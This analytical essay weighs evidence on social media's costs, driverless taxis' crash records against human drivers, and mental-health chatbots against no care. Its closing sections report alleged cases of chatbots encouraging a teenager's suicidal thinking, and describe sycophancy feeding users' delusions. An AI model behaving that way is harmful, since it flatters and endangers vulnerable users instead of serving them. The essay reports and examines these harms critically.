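Most earlier research assumed that people who stay off an app lose nothing when others join it. But the average TikTok user would be $55 worse off as the only person at their college without the app, and $24 better off if nobody there had it. A person without TikTok therefore loses $79 when everyone else has it. This makes keeping the app a sensible choice for a student, even though they would be better off if it had never arrived.

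This means we can't infer that an app benefits people from how many use it. Its users may prefer joining to being left out, but they weren't being left out before the app existed. Similarly, pedestrians were worse off after cities rebuilt their streets for cars. A company can even win customers by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that a teenager without an iPhone stands out.

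Among users who would prefer a world without their platform, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they still used it mainly because they feared missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phones. Students valued the existence of map apps highly, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

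The dollar figures call for some caution. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers had promised to shut the apps down across a college only if they recruited two-thirds of its students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubt probably did not create the result.

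The answers to a simpler question are less clear. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a month without it. Perhaps many of those who would pay wanted a shared break from TikTok but did not want it abolished. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, which was more than the share who would pay for a month without it.

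### The sceptics' case

Many researchers think that the public has greatly overestimated the harm from social media. Leaving Facebook in 2020 would have moved the average user only from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional state, roughly a fifth of the benefit of a typical psychological treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy. An effect this small can still matter when billions of people use a product, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that social media has ruined a generation.

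The evidence on teenagers is weaker still, because none of these experiments included anyone under 18. Researchers have mostly relied on correlations. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in 2019 and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Even that figure could overstate the harm if unhappiness leads teenagers to go online more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

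The psychologist Jonathan Haidt disagrees, arguing in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that the rise in teenage depression, especially among girls, followed the spread of smartphones and social media too closely to be a coincidence. But trends and correlations are poor evidence for either side. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data from 2020, the results differed from those of their experiment, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

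Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) puts the worry into historical perspective. It describes a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Adults later had similar fears about comics, television and video games. In 2012, the library historian Carol Tilley found that the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, the leading critic of comics, had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

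Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become alarmed about a new medium, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start from scratch, with little theory carried over from the last medium, and their work takes years. Before they have settled anything, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

Zuckerberg used a short version of this history at Georgetown when he warned against broad arguments that people had made about almost every technology "from the printing press to radio to TV". His argument fits badly with Shirky's defence, because if critics exaggerated the harm of television, social media had less harm to remove. Research by Matthew Gentzkow, who also worked on the deactivation experiments, suggests that television's critics were partly right. He used the staggered arrival of television in American cities, much as Braghieri and colleagues later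 used Facebook's. He and Jesse Shapiro found that watching television before starting school slightly raised children's later test scores, but in separate work he found that television noticeably reduced voter turnout.

A history of panics shows that alarm is weak evidence of harm, but it cannot show that a particular product is safe, and Orben does not use it that way. In 2022 she and her colleagues reported that, in British data, heavier social media use at certain ages predicted lower life satisfaction a year later. Those ages included about 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

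### Courts and age limits

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). The case involved a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury also held Google, which owns YouTube, liable. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

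The verdict is consistent with the small average effects, because an average near zero can include some people who suffer badly and others who benefit. The jury had to decide about one person, so its verdict is not evidence about the typical teenager.

Lawsuits have also revealed research that companies had not made public. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a filing by American school districts that described Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts alleged that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the findings. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. The reported result is in the same direction as the results of published experiments, so it adds more to the evidence that Meta knew of a possible harm than to estimates of its size.

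Australia has gone further than the courts. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. Work by Bursztyn and colleagues on college students suggests a good argument for such a rule, which is that it also applies to a child's friends. Taking away one child's account, or paying individuals to leave in an experiment, does not remove their friends' accounts.

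The first official result came in January 2026, when Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure does not show how many children have left, because one child can have several accounts and can open a new one with a false age. It also does not measure whether those who left feel better. Partial compliance could hurt some of them. If half of a class stays on Instagram, the children who obey the law lose a network their friends still use. For the average student in the American experiments, that was worse than either having the app or living where nobody had it.

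## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis do the same job as human drivers on the same streets, and authorities collect crash reports on both. No other AI system has such good evidence for a comparison with what it replaces. The largest American operator, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But driverless cars have passed stopped school buses and delayed fire engines, and people disagree about how much such failures should count against a lower average rate of injury crashes.

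### Positive risk balance and the 94% figure

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving. The second rule lets authorities license an automated system only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers call this standard *positive risk balance*, and it resembles a railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. The commission accepted that some risk would remain, as long as the balance was positive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, write that German carmakers in particular use the standard as a guide.

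Positive risk balance is a limit on marginal risk, with human driving as the baseline. That baseline could be average driving on today's roads, which includes drunk drivers and old cars, or a sober, attentive person driving a new car.

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from an American survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, summarised in 2015. Investigators gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events leading to it, and in 94% of cases that failure was the driver's. NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash. If a driver brakes too late on a dark, wet road, the critical reason is the late braking, even if street lights or a lower speed limit would have prevented the crash.

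The figure also doesn't show how many crashes a computer would avoid. Software doesn't drink, but it can misjudge another car's speed or fail to recognise a bus. In 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, re-examined the survey and estimated that only about a third of the crashes came from poor perception or from drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep. To prevent most of the others, companies would have to program their cars to choose safety over speed and convenience.

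### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
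|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

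Waymo does best at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It does worst in front-to-rear crashes, where it had 88, compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of all its injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them by running into the back of a Waymo. *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

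Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Since people crash more often in dense districts, they weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police.

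Without that last correction, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, reasoning that each prevented crash would have hurt at least one person. But 841 is a central estimate, and it falls to about 510 without the correction. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, so they may understate Waymo's advantage. The researchers also could not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

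The IIHS study is a useful independent check. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less common, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

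Results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of human benchmark also has a large effect. Waymo's cars had similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the human benchmark Waymo used was 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

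These results apply only to Waymo, because its competitors do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. This can show which situations give the cars trouble, but not how often they crash.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

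About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. With so few expected deaths, chance has a large effect on the actual number.

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has an e^(−N) chance of having no deaths in N hundred million miles, which falls to 5% when N is 3. So a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone can say with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo had driven slightly less than that by June 2026, but it drives millions of miles a week and has probably passed that distance since.

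But people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the company's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, and the human figures include blameless drivers too. Once a fleet has had some deaths, it needs more miles. How many depends on how much safer the cars really are. These are the distances that would give a fleet a four-in-five chance of proving itself safer than human drivers with 95% confidence:

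| True reduction in deaths per mile | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 630 million |
| 50% | about 2 billion |
| 20% | about 14 billion |
| 10% | about 60 billion |

By June 2026 Waymo had driven less than half of the shortest distance. The company does not claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

The national death rate is also only a rough baseline for city taxis. Koopman and Widen point out that deaths per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road are about five times those on its turnpike. The total combines miles driven by many software versions, which further complicates the comparison.

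Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars prevent deaths. They have had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Koopman and Widen doubt that milder crashes are a reliable guide to deaths, partly because one faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. That risk is real, but without such a failure, it is hard to see how cars that avoid 95% of serious-injury crashes could kill as many people as human drivers do.

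### Failures that the averages leave out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024.

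American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because its cars could slow or stop for such a bus and then drive past it. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to a Reuters report in KSEV Radio's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

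In 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of driverless taxis interfering with emergency crews. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that nobody could show for certain that these incidents had harmed anyone. Often a car had stopped because it could not handle a situation. Stopping protects the passengers and the people nearby, but it may delay an ambulance for someone several streets away. If that person died, crash statistics would not include the death.

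Groups of driverless cars can also fail at once. In August 2023 several Cruise taxis stalled in San Francisco when a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile phone network. Koopman and Widen warned a few months later that a power cut could also stall cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm, and the surge in requests caused a backlog. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

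Human drivers also pass school buses and block fire engines, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge, so these are shared harms. Without data on how often people do these things, nobody can tell whether driverless cars do them more. Failure of a whole fleet is closer to a new harm, because a million human drivers do not all become confused by the same thing at once. The danger grows with the size of the fleet. If a city depended on driverless cars, an earthquake could leave its streets blocked just when rescuers needed them.

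### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept positive risk balance as a minimum. They argue that a driverless car should meet five other requirements, and that a good score on one cannot make up for failing another.

Koopman and Widen want the baseline for risk balance to be like for like, with the same kinds of roads, weather and vehicles on both sides. Otherwise a company can take credit for safety that comes from new brakes. If automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer, the car may still be safer than the average vehicle even when its software drives worse than a person would. They call this a "risk subsidy", and cite an analysis of early users of one driver-assistance feature, who crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off. A risk subsidy does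 not seem to explain Waymo's results. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

Their second requirement is that driverless cars should not *transfer risk to vulnerable people*. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that the public might reject a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. So far, Waymo's record shows no such transfer to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, since its reductions for both are large. Transfers to smaller groups are harder to check for. Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district of San Francisco, though it also has an unusually high number of emergency calls.

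Koopman and Widen also want negligent driving to be extremely rare. Courts do not excuse a careless act because the person has a good record. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They think the manufacturer should be liable when its software runs a red light and kills someone, just as a human driver would be.

Companies should also follow the industry's own safety standards, though American law does not require them to. One of these, UL 4600, calls for a safety case. Such standards are most useful before launch, when there are no deaths or injuries to count. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and treats its crash comparisons as a later check.

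The fifth requirement is that companies meet *regulatory limits on each behaviour*. NHTSA usually looks for a specific defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and does not approve or ban a car based on its overall crash rate. The school bus inquiry is one example. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports another, a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo taxis after several cases of cars driving past closed ramps into construction sites. Waymo had to fix these problems no matter how few people its cars injured on average.

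Finally, Koopman and Widen ask for *fairness in who bears the risk and the blame*. They object to companies testing immature cars in poor districts, where injured people may receive less compensation. They also object to companies using test drivers as scapegoats. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was distracted. Investigators found serious failings in Uber's safety culture, but only the driver faced criminal charges.

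In the later essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all the dead are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would call that a success. The example is a good argument against judging cars only by total deaths, but a weaker one for treating every requirement as absolute. If a regulator compares enough small groups, some will seem worse off by chance, and Koopman and Widen do not say how large an increase in harm to one group would justify stopping a service that prevents many more injuries. Regulators can often avoid that choice by making the company fix the fault while its cars keep running.

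### Would a human driver have done better?

Another way to judge driverless cars is to ask of each crash whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided it. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the public will use this test whatever the statistics show, and applies it to the Cruise crash. The taxi did not slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but neither did the human driver beside it. It did not react when it detected the other car hitting her, and braked too late, though a person might have done no better. Neither the taxi nor Cruise's staff called the emergency services, but a shocked driver might also have left that to a passer-by. The taxi then drove off with her underneath, which no reasonable driver would have done, because anyone would have remembered hitting her and felt the car catch on something.

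In Waymo's tables, this would count as one serious-injury crash, the same as a crash nobody could have prevented. The crash-by-crash test shows which mistake engineers most need to correct.

Waymo's own test compares its software with a simulated driver who is sober and watching the hazard. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An attentive driver is a much higher standard than the average driver, but the comparison depends on Waymo's own model of human reactions.

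Koopman recognises that the test has a serious weakness, because it doesn't count the crashes that never happened. People also judge with hindsight, and most think they drive better than average. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Koopman imagines annual deaths falling from 40,000 to 40, with all 40 so horrific that no human driver would have caused them. The public might well be outraged, but a government that banned the cars for that reason would allow nearly 40,000 more deaths a year.

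Courts and engineers need to look at individual crashes to decide who should pay and what to fix. Average safety matters more when deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, because that decision affects everyone on the road.

### Which journeys driverless taxis replace

Safer cars could still increase injuries if they added enough traffic. Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so by the formula for net harm, its taxis prevent more injury crashes than they cause if more than about 18% of their miles replace human driving. Their total miles include those driven without a passenger, since an empty taxi can still hit someone. Taxis that mostly replace other taxis and private cars should easily exceed that share. Waymo uses the wrong condition when it replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before injuries increased.

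When a driverless ride replaces a bus or train journey, it replaces something much safer than human driving. Koopman worries that cheap driverless rides will draw people away from public transport, and suggests judging the whole transport system by deaths per person instead of deaths per mile.

American drivers are also a low standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unacceptable. In figures that Koopman and Widen cite from around 2022, the United States had one road death per 74 million miles and Britain one per 192 million. Britain's rate was about 60% lower, without any driverless taxis. Waymo answers that a country can have both driverless cars and safer roads. That is true, but a city still has to decide how to use its streets and money.

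### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument against delaying driverless cars until they are much safer than human drivers is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They built a computer model to forecast American road deaths under different policies. One policy allowed driverless cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while others delayed them until they were 75% or 90% safer. They also varied how quickly the cars would spread and improve. In the long run, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

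A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human drivers would kill 37,000 people a year, and driverless cars take 30 years to replace them at a steady pace. If the cars go on sale now, 10% safer than human drivers, and improve by four percentage points a year until they are 90% safer, they save about 430,000 lives over those 30 years. If they go on sale 15 years from now, already 90% safer, they save only about 125,000 in the same period. The early cars save fewer than 100 lives in their first year. Nearly all the advantage of starting early comes from having replaced more human drivers by the time the cars are very good.

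Later data bear on several of the model's assumptions, including how safe the cars are at launch. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an analysis that found 80% fewer injury crashes in Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. At least for injuries, Waymo therefore never had to choose between releasing a barely better car and waiting for a good one. Its record supports releasing a car that is already much safer, but it doesn't test the 10% policy.

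A regulator could not easily apply that policy. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 60 billion miles of driving, so the regulator would have to let the cars drive that far before it knew whether they met the condition. It could measure injuries instead, which are more common, but would then have to assume that deaths fall proportionally.

Driverless cars have also spread slowly. Waymo's total mileage up to June 2026 is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so that is the most lives Waymo's cars could have saved. The model's large savings in lives are still decades away, and they will shrink if human driving keeps getting safer, as it did in 2025.

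The model's results also depend on early crashes not setting the technology back. Cruise had been one of Waymo's main rivals, but a single crash and the company's lack of openness about it led to its end. If a bad launch led to a 15-year ban, starting early would save no more lives than waiting.

Koopman and Widen object that releasing immature cars puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. Waymo's injury figures suggest that people on the road today are already safer around its cars than around human drivers. A company with worse software might be imposing the risk Koopman and Widen describe, and the public can't tell as long as the company keeps its mileage private.

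## Chatbots compared with having no therapist or friend

Driverless cars replace human drivers, whose crashes the police record, but people who defend chatbots for therapy or companionship usually compare them with untreated depression or an evening with nobody to talk to. In those cases the chatbot replaces nobody, so any harm its replies cause is new. Some users also have a therapist or friend already, and the chatbot may displace something that was helping them.

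### "Better than nothing"

The argument for chatbots is that even a mediocre one would do some good, because most people with a mental illness get little or no care and a chatbot is cheap and available at any hour. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth College built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". He says there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, so giving each of them one hour a year would take up most of a provider's working time.

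*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 229 million people had depression in 2021 and 359 million had an anxiety disorder. Only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get even minimally adequate treatment. Waiting times average more than three months.

A shortage of therapists is only part of the reason people go without therapy. About 58% of people with clinical-level problems never seek professional help, and many of them think they don't need it or would rather cope alone. That could strengthen the case for chatbots, since someone who would never book an appointment might still message one. Jacobson does not want chatbots to replace therapists, and hopes the two can work together.

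### The Therabot trial

Jacobson's team ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, which composes its own replies instead of choosing from a script. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that the team recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety, a high risk of an eating disorder, or more than one of these. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The first group could then keep using Therabot for another four weeks without prompts.

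The team measured depression with a standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critical review of the trial, gives the average changes:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| After eight weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |

At four weeks, Therabot users also did better than people on the waiting list, by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.82 on worries about weight. Researchers call effects of that size large, but the groups were so small that the true values could plausibly be as low as 0.38 and 0.26.

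Dartmouth's announcement led with a 51% average fall in depression symptoms, but that figure covers only the Therabot group. By the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much without the chatbot, so a good part of the 51% would probably have happened anyway. Jacobson called the results comparable to the best outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial was randomly assigned to a therapist, so his comparison is between patients in different studies.

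The Therabot trial is good evidence for a supervised chatbot but much weaker evidence for an unsupervised one, because trained staff read Therabot's messages after it sent them. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and contacted participants 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. At that rate, about one intervention for every four users, a service with a million users would need some 260,000 interventions over a similar period. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

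### How a waiting list can flatter a treatment

Depression often improves without treatment, and people tend to join trials when they feel at their worst. A study without a control group cannot separate this natural improvement from the effect of treatment. Malgaroli (2025), for example, tracked the symptoms of 305 adults, all of whom used a mental health chatbot. Comparing users with people on a waiting list solves this problem, because people on the list also recover naturally.

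Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. Participants know which group they are in, and people who have just received a new treatment expect to feel better and may answer questionnaires accordingly. People who have been promised treatment next month may put off looking for help or changing anything themselves. When Toshi Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of therapy for depression in 2014, people on waiting lists did worse than people who were offered no treatment, which suggests that being on a waiting list can leave people worse off than they would usually be without treatment.

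Other control groups answer different questions:

| What the control group gets | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| No treatment and no promise of any | whether the chatbot beats going without |
| Another daily activity, such as puzzles | whether the benefit comes from the conversation or from the routine |
| An ordinary chatbot | whether the therapeutic design adds anything |
| A human therapist | whether the chatbot could replace one |

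Defenders can fairly reply that many patients are on a waiting list. For them, the only comparison that matters is between waiting with a chatbot and waiting without one. But the result of that comparison doesn't apply to someone who could see a therapist next week.

### Trials with stronger comparisons

In a three-week trial, Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no help. They analysed 147 adults, none of whom was in psychiatric treatment. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 0.47 standard deviations better with ChatMind than with no help, and 0.44 better with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The difference between the chatbots was close to zero, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for ChatMind. Only 39% of the ChatMind group used it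 as often as instructed. The people who got no help had been promised ChatMind afterwards, so they were in effect on a waiting list.

The same contrast appears in pooled trials. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no help. The pooled result against another conversational program slightly favoured the control group, with a wide margin of error. That result comes from only two trials, which compared an older program called MYLO with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions.

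*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a larger review that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The average benefit for depression was 0.21 standard deviations, a quarter of Therabot's effect on anxiety, and was not distinguishable from zero under a stricter statistical method. The effect on anxiety was not significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias, and few trials followed participants for more than three months.

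Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial of an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for social anxiety, with feedback from either a person or an AI. Participants expected more from the human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. This result is encouraging for services short of staff, but it does not show that an AI can do a therapist's whole job, since both groups followed an established course and only the feedback differed.

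Most of these trials tested models that companies have since replaced, so current chatbots may do better. The evidence so far suggests that chatbots ease depression slightly compared with no help, and it gives little reason to pay for a therapy chatbot instead of using an ordinary one.

### Loneliness

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, and their makers compare them with being alone. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran the most favourable experiments. They found that talking to an AI companion for about 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did, and more than watching videos did. Participants who used the companion daily for a week also felt less lonely after each session.

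*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested for effects that last beyond a single conversation by asking people to spend time every day for 21 days either with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or on word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that among the 183 participants Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. This is mildly reassuring because Replika did not drive people away from their friends, but friendships can take longer than three weeks to fade.

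*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a larger experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any topic they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that people struggle to control).

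In the experiment, neither the voice nor the topic made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The finding that drew most attention was a correlation between choosing to use the chatbot more and having worse outcomes, whatever group people were in. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more, and the study cannot show which. Since everyone in it used ChatGPT, it also cannot show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than not having one.

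### A million people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first two figures amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

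These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Around 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide each year, so a product with 800 million users will reach many such people. The estimates are also sensitive to small error rates. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce 800,000 false alarms. It presumably also misses people who hide what they are planning.

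OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 model gave an acceptable reply in 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate doesn't apply to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. To measure harm, researchers would have to find out what happened to people after such conversations and compare them with similar people who had no chatbot.

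### Harms alleged in lawsuits and case reports

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, killed himself. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026.

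Doctors and journalists have also described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. One likely cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which arises partly because training rewards replies that people like. A friend may express doubts to someone who believes that strangers are following him, but a sycophantic chatbot may help him look for more evidence for as long as he keeps asking. Other users have reportedly withdrawn from friends and family in favour of a chatbot.

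*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers on such harms. Thirty-two were purely conceptual, and only seven dealt mainly with delusions or psychosis. In tests with invented patients, chatbots' responses often fell short of clinical standards. Studies of dependence mostly report correlations with poor mental health, so cause and effect remain unclear, as they do for the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI study. The reviewers caution that media reports and untested legal claims are not representative and do not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

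A chat log that shows a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself is still strong evidence that the product failed badly, whatever its average effect. But the log cannot establish whether he would have survived if he had not used the chatbot, or how often such conversations occur.

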